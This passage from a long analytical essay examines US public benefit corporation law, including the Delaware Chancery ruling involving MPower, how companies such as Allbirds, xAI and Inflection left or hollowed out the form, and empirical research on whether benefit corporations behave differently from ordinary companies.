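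Stockholders with nearly 30% of the common stock, well above the 2% threshold, sued in August 2025. They accused the committee of breaching its fiduciary duties and the two firms of helping it do so. They argued that the adviser had not searched hard enough for a deal that would dilute them less, but they did not claim that the committee had neglected the students. Their suit led to the first ruling on PBC directors' duties.

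### Why the duty to get the best price did not apply

The stockholders relied on the *Revlon* doctrine, which comes from a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision. As *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* explains, directors of an ordinary corporation who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available to stockholders, and the court checks more closely than usual whether they went about it reasonably. Both sides accepted that the MPower deal was a change of control and that *Revlon* would have applied if MPower had been an ordinary corporation.

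Cook dealt with the two parts separately. The first is a standard of conduct, a rule about what directors must do. He held that it does not bind a PBC's directors, because they cannot make the highest price their only aim and also balance three interests as section 365(a) requires. Even the plaintiffs conceded that the court would have to modify *Revlon* for a PBC.

Suppose one buyer offers $1 trillion for an AI company and another, with a much better safety record, offers $900 billion. If an ordinary corporation's board has decided to sell, it has to take the $1 trillion, assuming both offers are equally certain to go through. A PBC's board may take the $900 billion, but the ruling doesn't require it to prefer the safer buyer.

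The second part of the doctrine is a standard of review, which sets how closely a judge checks what directors did. It is the same intermediate test under which craigslist's poison pill failed. Cook thought it might still apply to a PBC, since directors who sell a company face the same temptations whatever its legal form. He called this "PBC enhanced scrutiny" and suggested that a court applying it might ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He did not decide whether Delaware has such a test, because the safe harbour was enough to end the case.

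The question matters because the new test could be the first to make a judge review the balance that directors strike. Cook cites a milder version from a 2014 article by Frederick Alexander, who wrote the PBC guidebook, and several co-authors. Under that version, a court might check whether directors had made a reasonable effort to get the most total value out of a sale, then leave them to divide that value between stockholders and everyone else. An AI company's board would have to run a proper sale but could still give safety almost no weight when it compared the bids. Either version would apply to a sale of control, not to the release of a dangerous model.

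### Why the claim failed

To get past the safe harbour, the stockholders had to allege facts suggesting that the committee had failed at least one of its conditions. They admitted that all three members were disinterested, so the remaining questions were whether the members were informed and whether any sensible person could have approved the deal.

The statute does not define "informed". Under the business judgment rule, directors fail to inform themselves only if they are grossly negligent, which in Delaware means close to reckless. The stockholders conceded that they had no facts to show this. Under enhanced scrutiny, a plaintiff has to show only that the directors' efforts were unreasonable. Cook thought the claim failed under both standards, so he did not choose between them. PBC directors have to inform themselves about all three interests, and the complaint attacked only the search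 for a better price, which concerned one of them.

The stockholders then argued that the committee had not balanced anything. They first raised this in a later brief, which can't add to a complaint, and they had no facts to support it. They pointed out that the record showed no balancing, but Cook replied that they had to show a failure to balance, and the committee didn't have to disprove one. The law firm Cooley highlights this in its guidance for PBC boards. MPower's directors won because nobody had properly alleged a failure to balance, and the court never found that they had balanced the interests.

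Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* reads the ruling to mean that a plaintiff must show directors were uninformed about all three interests. If that is right, it could be very hard to win a suit on behalf of the mission. A strict reading might protect an AI company's board that studied the profits from a release in detail but never asked about the danger, because the board had informed itself about one interest. I would not expect judges to go that far. The court noted that a plaintiff might show bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the interests, though section 365(c) would then be an obstacle unless there was a conflict of interest.

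On the last condition, Cook equated a decision that no sensible person would approve with "waste", an old concept in Delaware law. For a deal to be waste, the company "would literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". MPower got the cash it needed, so the deal was not waste.

Under this reading, if an AI company's release earned it $4 billion and caused an expected $500 billion of harm to other people, the release would not be waste, because waste depends on what the company receives and not on harm to outsiders. The words of section 365(b) could support a broader test, since few people of sound judgment would approve of such a release. MPower's stockholders never argued the point, so a later court could still adopt the broader test.

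Cook dismissed the claim against the committee and, as a result, the claim against the two investment firms. Some of Delaware's other protections only shield directors from having to pay damages, so a plaintiff may still be able to sue an outsider who helped them breach their duties. Section 365(b) treats the directors as having met their duties, so there is no breach that an outsider could have assisted. The same reasoning would protect an investor who pressed an AI company's board to release a model early, as long as the board stayed within the safe harbour.

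An ordinary corporation might have won this case too. In 2025 Delaware widened section 144 of its corporation law, which protects certain deals if disinterested directors approve them in good faith and without gross negligence. Cook wrote that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim on that ground. Greco and Guarnera note that section 144 is available to every Delaware corporation. An ordinary board that sells control still has a duty to seek the best price, but stockholders may now find it much harder to win a lawsuit for breach of that duty.

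### The ruling protects either choice

Suppose two boards face the earlier decision, in which delaying a release costs stockholders $4 billion and spares outsiders an expected $10 billion of harm. Neither board has a conflict of interest, and both read and discuss the safety tests and financial forecasts. One board delays the release, and the other goes ahead with it.

If an investor who wants the $4 billion sues the first board, and an investor who cares about safety sues the second, both lose. This is because the judge in each case applies the safe harbour and does not compare the $10 billion with the $4 billion.

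This protection helps a board that wants to put safety first. Cooley tells boards that they may accept less for stockholders than an unconstrained sale would bring. A board that puts profit first gets the same protection if it considers the danger before acting. The duty is easiest to enforce against a board that never considered the danger, or one whose members stood to gain personally.

*Drakes Landing* is not strong authority on these questions, because it is one trial judge's decision, which does not bind the Delaware Supreme Court, and the plaintiffs conceded most of the points that a better-prepared opponent would have contested. It also shows how slowly a lawsuit can move. The court refused to speed the case up, and the ruling came almost a year after the complaint and sixteen months after MPower signed the deal, in which time an AI company can release several models.

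### What board records could reveal

MPower's stockholders argued that they could not have known whether the committee had balanced the interests. Cook had little sympathy, because they could have asked for the company's records before they sued. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a stockholder inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The stockholder needs a credible reason for suspicion but doesn't have to own a minimum amount of stock. A person with one Anthropic share could make a request, although only investors with $2 million of stock between them could then sue over the balancing duty.

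Since 2025 the law has mostly limited these requests to formal papers, including board minutes and the materials that directors received before they took a decision. The company can insist that the stockholder keep them confidential. In a dispute over an AI model, they could show:

- whether the directors received the results of safety tests before they approved the release, and how long they had to read them
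- whether anybody told them that the company's own safety staff objected
- whether they discussed delaying or restricting the model, and what they thought this would cost
- whether any director had a personal interest in the outcome.

Papers like these could give a plaintiff the facts that MPower's stockholders lacked. If the directors received forty pages on revenue and nothing on safety, they would find it hard to argue that they were informed about all three interests.

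The law firm Cooley expects minutes to be the main exhibit in future cases, and advises boards to record at the time that they weighed every interest. Greco and Guarnera give similar advice. Having to write something down will make some boards think harder about the mission, but others will add a sentence saying they considered the public, and a judge will find it difficult to tell which boards gave it real thought. The test results and warnings that directors received are better evidence than the minutes, because they show what the board knew when it decided.

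Board papers are also of little use when executives decide on a release without the board, because the minutes may not mention the decision. Section 365(b) protects decisions, so it might not cover directors who never made one. But a stockholder seeking damages from them would still have to overcome section 365(c).

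## Can a company drop its mission or sell it away?

The duty to balance lasts only as long as a company remains a PBC, and Delaware law makes it easy to stop being one. The company can amend its charter to remove the public benefit or replace it with one that is easier to meet. It can also merge into an ordinary corporation, or sell its business to a buyer that has no such duty. An AI company can even keep its charter but lose nearly everything else, if another company hires its researchers and licenses its technology.

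### How Delaware eased the way out

The board proposes charter amendments, and the stockholders vote on them. Under Delaware's original 2013 PBC law, an ordinary corporation needed approval from 90% of every class of its shares, including classes that normally have no vote, to become a PBC. A PBC needed approval from two-thirds of every class to give up that status or change its public benefit.

The law also gave appraisal rights to stockholders who had not voted for a company to become a PBC. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that these stockholders could ask a court to set the fair value of their stock and cash out at that price. Investors who had bought shares because of a company's mission got no such right if the company later amended its charter to drop that mission.

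Delaware lowered these barriers twice. In 2015 it cut the entry vote to two-thirds of the voting stock and ended the appraisal right at publicly traded companies. House Bill 341, which the governor signed on 16 July 2020, lowered the vote needed to become a PBC or stop being one from two-thirds to a simple majority, according to Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Will Make It Easier*. The bill also abolished the special appraisal right altogether.

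Nevada, where xAI was incorporated, still has strict rules, set out in the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*.

| Law | Vote to enter the form | Vote to leave it or rewrite the benefit | Buyout right for those who opposed entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware, 2013 | 90% of every class | Two-thirds of every class | Yes |
| Delaware, 2015 | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Two-thirds of the voting stock | Not at publicly traded companies |
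| Delaware, since 2020 | Majority of the voting stock | Majority of the voting stock | No |
| Nevada | Two-thirds of every class | Two-thirds of every class | Yes |

Lawyers who explained the 2020 change mostly gave reasons for making it easier to become a PBC. An article on JD Supra, which carries law firms' publications, suggests that appraisal rights had deterred some companies from converting because they might have had to buy out objecting stockholders in cash. If the holders of 10% of a $1 billion company had all demanded a buyout, it would have needed about $100 million. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) presents the change as confirmation that Delaware is the friendliest state for PBCs.

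The case for making exit easier is weaker. Mondaq's *Delaware Legislature Passes Amendment on Public Benefit Corporations* points out that Delaware also requires a majority for an ordinary company's charter amendments and mergers, so the change at least made the rules consistent. Investors may also accept a mission more readily if they know they can remove it. But easier removal gives less protection to anyone relying on the mission. A founder with 60% of the votes used to need support from the holders of nearly 7% more to drop it, but has needed no other votes since 2020.

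A company can set a higher bar in its own charter, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have added other locks.

### Selling the company or its business

A merger also needs only a majority. Even before 2020, the two-thirds rule covered only mergers in which a PBC's stockholders received shares in an ordinary company, so it did not apply to a buyer who paid cash. Such a buyer could keep the PBC as a subsidiary with its mission intact, but as the sole stockholder it could amend the charter at any time.

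In an asset sale, the company sells its property but keeps its charter, so it remains a PBC. It must still balance interests in running whatever it has left, which may be little more than cash. The buyer takes on no such duty. Delaware requires a majority vote if the sale covers all or substantially all of the assets. Nevada requires a two-thirds vote of every class for such a sale, unless it is part of the company's regular business, and for any merger that would end the company's benefit status.

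### Allbirds becomes an AI business

Allbirds, a listed shoe company whose stated public benefit was environmental conservation, combined an asset sale with a charter amendment in 2026. According to its *Proxy Statement* (2026), sent to stockholders before the vote, the shoe business was losing money. In March the company agreed to sell that business, along with the Allbirds name, for $39 million before adjustments. The remaining company planned to buy AI chips and lease them out, and arranged to borrow up to $50 million that lenders could convert into stock.

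The board told stockholders that the new business would be "less focused on the public benefit of environmental conservation". It had also considered how PBC status might affect the company's financing and strategic options. The board could have proposed a new public benefit to suit the new business, but it asked stockholders to let the company become an ordinary corporation.

The amendment needed two-thirds of all the votes that stockholders could cast. Delaware had not required this since 2020, so the higher threshold presumably came from Allbirds' own charter. On 3 June stockholders cast 26,898,660 votes in favour and 28,038 against, with 8,315 abstentions, according to Allbirds' *Form 8-K* (2026). The votes in favour were 99.9% of those cast for or against and about 85% of all possible votes, so the higher threshold did not change the result.

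Allbirds had two classes of stock. Class B shares made up 29% of the total but carried ten votes each, so their holders had about 80% of the votes and could have passed the amendment even if every Class A stockholder had opposed it.

### xAI leaves without telling anyone

Elon Musk's xAI incorporated in Nevada as an ordinary for-profit company on 9 March 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023), a page from SilverFlume, the state's business portal. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reports that xAI became a benefit corporation in April. The company named no specific purpose beyond the general one that Nevada gives every benefit corporation, which is to benefit society and the environment.

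The status brought xAI some good publicity. Under Nevada's law, the company itself assesses whether it is keeping its commitment. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported a stricter requirement, that an outsider would have to make this assessment each year.

In May 2024 xAI amended its articles again and gave up its benefit corporation status. Nevada law required approval from the holders of at least two-thirds of every class of its shares. As a private company, xAI did not have to explain the change publicly or publish the vote.

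Musk was by then in a legal fight with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. xAI joined the lawsuit in November 2024 and described itself to the court as a Nevada benefit corporation, although it had given up that status six months earlier. Musk and xAI repeated the description in their *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 22 May, where xAI said it was suing partly to make sure that companies develop AI safely and responsibly, for the sake of "society at large". According to a footnote, the court's order had limited what the plaintiffs could change from the previous version. That may be why the description remained in 2025, but it does not explain why xAI used it in 2024.

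Hardly anyone seems to have noticed when xAI stopped being a public benefit corporation. OpenAI (2025) also called xAI a public benefit corporation in a court filing of April 2025, although it had good reason to look for weaknesses in its opponent's case. The Future of Life Institute still listed xAI as a benefit corporation in its safety index that July. News of the exit came out in August 2025, about fifteen months later. The amendment had been on file with the state all along, but Nevada is one of sixteen states where the Grunin Center found signs of benefit companies and no comprehensive public list of them.

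xAI's annual benefit reports should have given outsiders something to check. Nevada requires a benefit corporation to send one to its shareholders within 120 days of the end of its financial year, or together with another annual report, and to post it on its website. If xAI's financial year followed the calendar, its first report was due at the end of April 2024, just before it left the form. The Future of Life Institute cites the reporting rule in its account of the exit but mentions no report from xAI. By leaving in May, xAI avoided ever owing a second one.

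The state could not easily have stepped in either. Nevada's attorney general is not on the statute's list of people who can sue a benefit corporation for departing from its mission, although the July index credited the attorney general with that power.

xAI bought Musk's social network X in March 2025 in a $33 billion deal paid in stock, according to Fortune (2026). Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, then acquired xAI in February 2026, as Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, reported. The AI business took the name SpaceXAI that July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Benefit status would probably not have stood in the way of the sale. SpaceX could have bought the shares, kept xAI as a benefit corporation, and then ended the status itself as the only shareholder.

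### Inflection's staff move to Microsoft

Inflection AI remained a PBC even after it lost most of its staff and changed its business. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 employees. According to press reports, Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, most of it for a licence to use Inflection's models. Inflection used the money to pay back its investors, appointed a new chief executive and switched from its chatbot to selling AI to businesses.

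A deal like this is not one of the exits that Delaware law regulates. Inflection did not amend its charter or merge with Microsoft. Employees are not a company's property, so they can leave without a stockholder vote. Licensing technology is not normally a sale either, because the company still owns the technology and, if the licence is non-exclusive, can license it to others. Inflection's directors did have to balance the three interests when they approved the licence. But once the researchers moved, they worked for an ordinary corporation whose directors had no duty to consider Inflection's mission.

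In September 2024, Britain's competition regulator decided that Microsoft's hiring and licensing amounted to a merger, although the deal wasn't structured as one. That gave the regulator the power to investigate, but it then cleared the deal. Corporate law has no similar test for whether a PBC has in effect handed over its business.

The easiest way for an AI company to sell its mission away may be to license its models to a rival that also hires its researchers. A leading AI company depends heavily on a few hundred researchers and on model files that can be copied, whereas a factory or a shoe brand is hard to transfer without selling it.

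### What does a public vote cost?

If a majority can remove a mission, the mission seems to bind directors only as long as the controlling stockholders want it to. Control can change quickly, as at MPower, the student-loan company. Once its two rescuers convert their debt into stock, they could end its commitment to international students without anyone else's vote.

The usual reply is that a company hurts itself by dropping its mission in public. A listed company has to publish its reasons, hold a vote and report the result, which gives employees, customers and journalists time to object. Allbirds' stockholders had 26 days between the date of the proxy statement and the meeting. An AI company that recruits researchers by promising to put safety before profit could lose many of them in that time. In May 2025, after public opposition, OpenAI dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control. But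 critics had also asked two attorneys general to intervene, so publicity alone may not have been enough.

The Allbirds and xAI cases offer little support for this reply. Allbirds had little to lose, because it was selling the brand whose customers might have cared. xAI faced no visible consequences for over a year, and during that time it could keep presenting itself as a company with a public mission. The consequences depend on people finding out, which is much more likely at a listed company than at a private one.

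Restoring Delaware's two-thirds vote would not have changed either outcome, since both companies had to meet that threshold anyway. Nevada's rule that every class must approve separately could have made a difference at Allbirds. If all the Class B holders voted yes, the other yes votes came from about 24% of the Class A shares, far short of two-thirds. Nearly all the missing Class A votes belonged to people who did not vote, so a class vote would have saved the company's mission through small investors' low turnout rather than their support for it.

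A board that wants to favour profit seldom needs to give up public benefit status, so the small number of companies known to have given it up does not prove that missions are secure. In both Delaware and Nevada, a board can usually choose profit in a particular decision once it has considered the other interests. By giving up the status, xAI freed itself mainly from the annual public report and from the risk that one of its own directors, or a shareholder with 2% of a class of its stock, would sue over its mission.

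## Do benefit corporations behave differently from other companies?

*The Value of a Public Benefit Corporation* (Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, 2021) argues that PBCs are unlikely to act differently from other companies, because their stockholders elect and replace directors in the same way. A PBC's board can also run the company much as an ordinary board would. Supporters of the form expect directors who must consider workers, customers and the environment to treat them better.

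Researchers have not settled whether benefit corporations behave differently from other companies. They know a fair amount about who adopts the form and who invests in it, but much less about how these companies treat people. Chen and Mezzanotti studied every PBC registered in Delaware through 2024 and concluded in June 2026 that it "remains open" whether PBCs deliver on their social commitments.

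### Which companies adopt the form

Benefit corporations are a small minority of companies. The sociologist Ellen Berrey counted 7,704 formed in the United States between 2010 and 2018. Berrey's later report, *Organizational Characteristics of US Benefit Corporations* (2020), concludes that the form serves a subset of firms and has fallen short of its promise to overturn shareholder supremacy.

Chen and Mezzanotti counted 5,588 PBCs in Delaware's records, about 1% of corporations formed there since 2013, and 513 limited liability companies with a similar status. New registrations peaked at roughly 700 in 2020 and fell to about 400 a year by 2023.

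Critics suspect that many benefit corporations want the label for marketing, which they call purpose washing. If so, the form should be most common among companies that sell to the public, since shoppers are more likely than business clients to pay extra for a good cause. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) tested this in *The Future or Fancy?* using 295 Delaware PBCs that raised money from investors between 2013 and 2019. Only about a third sold mainly to consumers, but these raised more, about $13.7 million each compared with $6.6 million for the rest.

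Much of that gap comes from one company, the online insurer Lemonade, which raised $480 million. Lemonade is presumably in the consumer group, whose average without it would be $8.7 million. Dorff and colleagues say their data cannot show whether PBCs engage in purpose washing.

Chen and Mezzanotti used a better benchmark by comparing PBCs with ordinary companies that also had venture capital. Consumer businesses made up 28% of the PBCs and 16% of the others. But PBCs were also more common among companies that sell products and services to other businesses (16% against 11%), where the label should help less. So marketing to shoppers is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

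### Most early benefit corporations did not publish their reports

Most states, though not Delaware, require benefit corporations to publish an annual benefit report, and this is the easiest of their duties to check. For *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), Murray looked in July 2014 for the reports of 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. Of these, 23 had dissolved, merged or become inactive. Murray searched every page of the remaining companies' websites and wrote to the 24 that had no website. Murray contacted them all within a single week so that word would not spread and lead companies to write reports hurriedly.

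Only 8 of the 100 active companies had a report, though Murray had expected between 30 and 60. Of the 24 companies without a website, two replied that they had never written a report and 22 did not answer. Excluding those 22 raises the rate only to about 10%. One manager said the company had no revenue yet, apparently unaware that the law still required a report.

These were mostly new companies in the first years of a new law, and some of those that didn't report may have been close to shutting down. Reporting may well have improved since 2014. A company with a large legal department is also less likely to overlook the duty, so the 8% reporting rate is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic will do. A missing report also doesn't prove bad conduct, since a company can treat its workers well without writing about it. But the reports were supposed to show outsiders whether a company had kept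 its promises, and for 92% of these companies outsiders had no report to read.

Listed companies get more legal advice, and some have used it to bind themselves further. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* compares the charters of the nineteen PBCs that had ever been publicly traded with those of ordinary companies of similar size from the same state, 359 charters in all. A few PBCs had added several provisions that protect their mission, others had added none, and most fell in between. PBCs were more likely to add these provisions if their law firm had more experience with the form, so some weak charters may be due to inexperienced lawyers rather than founders who never meant to keep the mission. The study covers only what companies promised in their charters, so it doesn't show whether they behaved differently.

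### Green patents and survival

Chen and Mezzanotti report that PBCs are significantly more likely than other start-ups to file patents on environmental technology, but no more likely to file patents in general. This fits the idea that PBCs direct their research towards social goals. However, a company may never use the inventions it patents, and patent filings don't measure how much it pollutes or what it pays its staff.

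If companies with a mission regularly gave up profit, more of them might go out of business. Staples and Sharma (2026) tested this in *Social Mission and Startup Survival*, using California companies formed in 2012 and 2013. They compared the new benefit corporations on the state's list with a random sample of ordinary corporations from the same years. They left out older companies that had converted, since a business that has already lasted ten years is more likely to last another ten.

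| | Companies in the 2025 comparison | Still active in 2025 | Share still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit corporations | 99 | 18 | 18% |
| Ordinary corporations | 138 | 34 | 25% |

Staples and Sharma found no statistically significant difference in survival, and concluded that a social mission does not materially affect it. Their samples were too small to support that conclusion. The usual margin of error on the gap of six percentage points is about ten points in either direction, so the true survival rate of benefit corporations could be anywhere from 17 points lower than that of ordinary companies to 4 points higher. The study does make a very large difference unlikely.

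"Active" here means in good legal standing with the state, which is not quite the same as being in business. To check the measure, Staples and Sharma followed the 105 companies that were inactive in 2016 and found that only two had become active again by 2025.

### Do investors expect a difference?

Investment in PBCs offers some indirect evidence of how they behave. If PBCs routinely sacrificed profit, investors who only want profit should avoid them or invest less.

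Dorff and colleagues found that traditional venture capital firms invest in PBCs, but in smaller amounts than in ordinary companies. They compared 345 funding rounds for PBCs with almost 22,000 rounds in which the same investors backed ordinary companies. The median round was $2 million for a PBC and $2.9 million for the others. The gap was small for the youngest companies and large for older ones. In late-stage rounds, the median was $5 million for PBCs and $21 million for ordinary companies. PBCs still raised less after the researchers adjusted for age, stage, industry and year. One possible reason is that investors accept the risk of an unfamiliar legal form when little money is at stake and become more careful as the sums grow.

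Chen and Mezzanotti found no such discount. In their data, which run two years longer, the average PBC deal raised $20.3 million and the average ordinary deal $18.8 million. The two results are closer than they look, because a few very large deals can raise an average without changing the median. They also found that PBC investments were more likely to end in a stock market listing than the same investors' other deals in the same industry and year. None of the venture-backed PBCs that had gone public gave up PBC status before or around its listing, although Allbirds did so five years later.

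So investors have not treated the form as a serious threat to their returns, but the investment figures don't show why. Investors may think that PBCs behave like any other company, or that PBCs behave better and good conduct pays for itself, for instance by attracting loyal staff. Or they may expect to lose some money and not mind.

*Does Benefit Corporation Status Matter to Investors?* (2021) supports the last explanation for some investors. Cooper and Weber surveyed 136 investors and 57 business students, who expected a benefit corporation to be more socially responsible in future even when an ordinary company had the same responsibility rating. About a third preferred to invest in benefit corporations even when ordinary companies offered higher returns. The true share is probably lower, because it is easier to give up returns in a survey than with real savings. The first result is more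 worrying, because it means the name alone raises expectations.

### Studies of certified B Corps

Much of the research cited about benefit corporations is about certified B Corps. To certify a company, B Lab charges a fee, scores the company's answers about its treatment of workers, customers, communities and the environment, and checks those answers. For most of the programme's history, a company needed at least 80 points out of 200 to pass. A company can become a benefit corporation without passing any such test. If B Corps were found to pollute less, the reason could be that B Lab rejects companies that pollute more.

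Staples and Sharma summarise two 2024 studies of B Corps' financial performance. Bringas-Fernández and colleagues found that financial results were worse in the short term after certification, but that the gap then narrowed. Asma-Arikan and Tosun found that B Corps did about as well as other companies or worse, depending on how they financed themselves. B Lab itself reports that B Corps were less likely to fail during the Covid-19 pandemic. But struggling companies are less likely to pay for certification, so that comparison may only show that B Corps were stronger to begin with.

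### Why a plain comparison is not enough

The same problem, called selection, affects the studies of benefit corporations. Founders who care about the climate are more likely to choose this legal form and also more likely to work on clean technology. They might have filed the same green patents if they had chosen an ordinary corporation. A researcher who compares the two groups will find a difference even if the legal form has no effect.

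The higher rate at which PBCs raise venture capital may partly reflect companies that became PBCs after they found investors. Chen and Mezzanotti found that 11.2% of PBCs raised venture capital within three years of founding, compared with 5.6% of ordinary start-ups, but some of those PBCs started as ordinary corporations and converted later. Of the 943 converts they identified, 372 also raised venture capital. Nearly 80% of these converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or after it, so in many cases the investment came before the conversion. When Chen and Mezzanotti excluded converts and compared companies founded in the same year, the gap shrank from 5.6 percentage points to 2.9.

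To find out what the form itself does, a researcher could follow companies before and after they convert and compare them with similar companies that never do. Here is an example with invented figures for workplace injuries per 100 workers:

| | Three years before conversion | Three years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that converted | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Similar companies that did not | 5 | 4 | −1 |

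These figures give no evidence that conversion reduced injuries, because injuries fell by one in both groups and the converts had fewer from the start. A researcher who looked only at the last three years, when the converts had 3 injuries and the other companies had 4, could wrongly credit conversion for the difference. One who looked only at the converts could wrongly credit it for the decline. If injuries at the converts had fallen to 2, the extra reduction of one would be some evidence that conversion helped. Economists call this comparison of changes difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the conversion, so the researcher should also check that injuries were changing in parallel beforehand.

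In February 2021 Veeva Systems, which sells software to drug companies, became the first large listed company to convert to a PBC, after about 99% of the votes cast were in favour. Its stated purpose is to make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs. Its revenue grew by 33% in the financial year that ended just before the conversion, and by only 10% in the third year after it. The new duty may not have caused the slowdown, because growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, and many software companies had a boom during the pandemic that did not last. We would need to compare Veeva with similar companies to judge whether the conversion made any difference.

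The 943 Delaware conversions would be a good place to start such a study. A researcher could match each convert with an ordinary company of the same age, size and industry, then track pay, injuries or emissions at both. Two difficulties would remain. First, almost 12% of the conversions among venture-backed companies happened in the quarter when the company received its first venture money, about twice the rate of any nearby quarter. A company with new money can raise wages whatever its legal form, so its match would need to have received a similar amount at about the same time. Second, a company may convert because its managers have just decided to run it differently. They might have made the same changes without converting, and a researcher could not tell this from the company's past records.

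Studying an unexpected policy change avoids some of this problem. After states restricted the use of social criteria in public investment, the share of start-ups there that incorporated as PBCs fell by 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average share of 1.4% across the sample. Some founders in those states presumably chose an ordinary corporation only because of the new policy, so one could compare start-ups there with start-ups elsewhere. But the policies also changed what investors wanted, and investors influence how companies behave, so they could account for any difference in conduct.

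Comparing companies on either side of a close stockholder vote would be the nearest thing to an experiment. A company where 51% voted to convert is probably very similar to one where 49% did, so later differences between them could more safely be attributed to the benefit corporation form. But boards rarely propose a conversion they expect stockholders to reject, and votes like Veeva's are far from close.

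### Kickstarter's union and its layoffs

Single cases show what directors and managers chose when the mission became inconvenient, though they cannot replace such a study. Kickstarter, a website where the public funds creative projects, became a PBC in 2015. It promised to give 5% of its after-tax profit to arts education and to groups that fight inequality.

In March 2019 some of Kickstarter's employees announced that they were forming a union. Management refused to recognise it without a formal vote. In September the company fired two organisers but denied that their union work was the reason. The employees took the matter to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects the right to organise, and Kickstarter later settled one organiser's case by agreeing to provide back pay. In February 2020 the staff voted for the union by 46 to 37.

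The pandemic then cut the number of new projects on the site by about a third. In May 2020 Kickstarter lost nearly 40% of its staff to layoffs and voluntary departures. The new union negotiated four months' pay for those who lost their jobs.

Employees are among the people a company's conduct affects, so Kickstarter's directors had to balance their interests against shareholders' financial interests and the company's public benefit. That duty did not prevent the directors from resisting the union or laying off staff. A board could reasonably think that a smaller Kickstarter was better for artists than a bankrupt one. The employees got their back pay, their vote and their negotiated severance through labour law, which would have given them the same rights at an ordinary corporation. Perhaps the company's stated values made its staff more willing to organise, or made management more generous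 in the talks, but either would be hard to prove.

### Danone removes its chief executive

Danone, the French food company, adopted a stricter version of the form. A 2019 French law lets a business become a *société à mission*, or company with a mission. Such a company must write social and environmental goals into its articles, set up a committee to monitor them, and have an independent body check its progress. Danone's shareholders approved the change in June 2020 with more than 99% of the vote. Emmanuel Faber, the chairman and chief executive, told them they had toppled the statue of Milton Friedman, the economist who argued that a company's social responsibility is to increase its profits.

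The pandemic hurt Danone's sales of bottled water, and its shares did worse than those of rivals such as Nestlé. In November 2020 Faber announced a plan to cut up to 2,000 jobs. Two investment firms, Bluebell Capital and Artisan Partners, campaigned for new leadership, although they held only small stakes. On 1 March 2021 the board decided that Faber would step down as chief executive once it had found a successor, but stay on as chairman. Two weeks later it removed him from both posts.

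The investors complained mainly about poor returns and about Faber holding both top jobs. A board may replace a chief executive for either reason while keeping the mission, and Danone remained a *société à mission* after he left. This weakens the case of critics of such forms, who often cite his removal as proof that shareholders will not tolerate a mission that costs them money. Faber had planned the job cuts while Danone was a *société à mission*, so the mission had not stopped its strongest advocate from putting costs first.

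The case does show that the legal form gives little protection to people who champion a mission. The independent body had to check Danone's progress towards its social and environmental goals, but it had no say over who ran the company. The board decided that nine months after the vote, under pressure from investors who cared about the share price.

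## Does a duty to consider others change directors' decisions?

Constituency statutes are state laws that let directors consider people other than stockholders. Most applied automatically to companies that had never asked for them, so studies of these statutes avoid much of the selection problem that affects studies of benefit corporations. Thirty-five states adopted one between 1984 and 2006, which lets researchers compare companies before and after adoption, or look at what directors did with their new freedom.

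The results seem to conflict. Directors who sold their companies under these laws obtained almost nothing for employees or communities, but other researchers report that companies under the same laws produced more patents and became more valuable.

### What directors obtained when they sold their companies

States passed many of these laws during the wave of hostile takeovers in the 1980s. Labour unions supported them, hoping that directors would protect jobs when a buyer appeared. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita (2021), in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain*, checked whether directors had done so. They studied 110 listed companies in 17 states that private equity firms bought between 2000 and 2019 for at least $50 million each. Private equity firms usually buy companies largely with borrowed money and have strong reasons to cut costs. Earlier research had found that employment at listed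 companies fell by 13% within two years of such buyouts, relative to similar companies.

Bebchuk and colleagues read the sale contracts and the documents sent to stockholders. Most of the boards had bargained hard. Talks with the buyer typically lasted almost six months, and the price improved in 78% of the deals.

| Group | What directors obtained for it |
|---|---|
| Stockholders | On average, 30% more than the market price |
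| Top executives | A median of $8 million per company, on top of gains on their shares |
| Employees | Limits on firing in 3% of deals; pay and benefits kept up for a time, usually a year, in 68% |
| Local communities | A promise to keep the headquarters in place in 8% of deals, and to continue local investment or giving in 4% |
| Customers | A promise to respect the existing privacy policy, in one deal |
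| Suppliers, creditors, the environment | Nothing |

Even these promises were weak. In 94% of the deals, the contract said that outsiders such as employees could not enforce it. The pay protection covered only people the buyer chose to keep.

The buyers of the food company Heinz were among the few acquirers that made promises to the community, pledging to keep the company's headquarters in Pittsburgh and continue its local giving. Stockholders received 20% more than the market price, and executives received $179 million in addition to the gains on their shares. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced it would cut 600 jobs in the United States and Canada, 350 of them in Pittsburgh.

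Bebchuk and colleagues did not compare these deals with sales in states that had no constituency statute. They argue that the comparison was unnecessary because a law cannot have produced protections that hardly exist. This is right about the contracts, but some boards may have used the law to refuse a harmful buyer, and those refusals would not appear among completed sales. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that a board worried about layoffs could have accepted a slightly lower price in exchange for limits on firing, which would have left everyone better off than no sale. If many boards had cared, some should have made that trade. The reply is persuasive, though it assumes that buyers would have agreed to limits that employees could enforce.

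### Patents, share value and hiring

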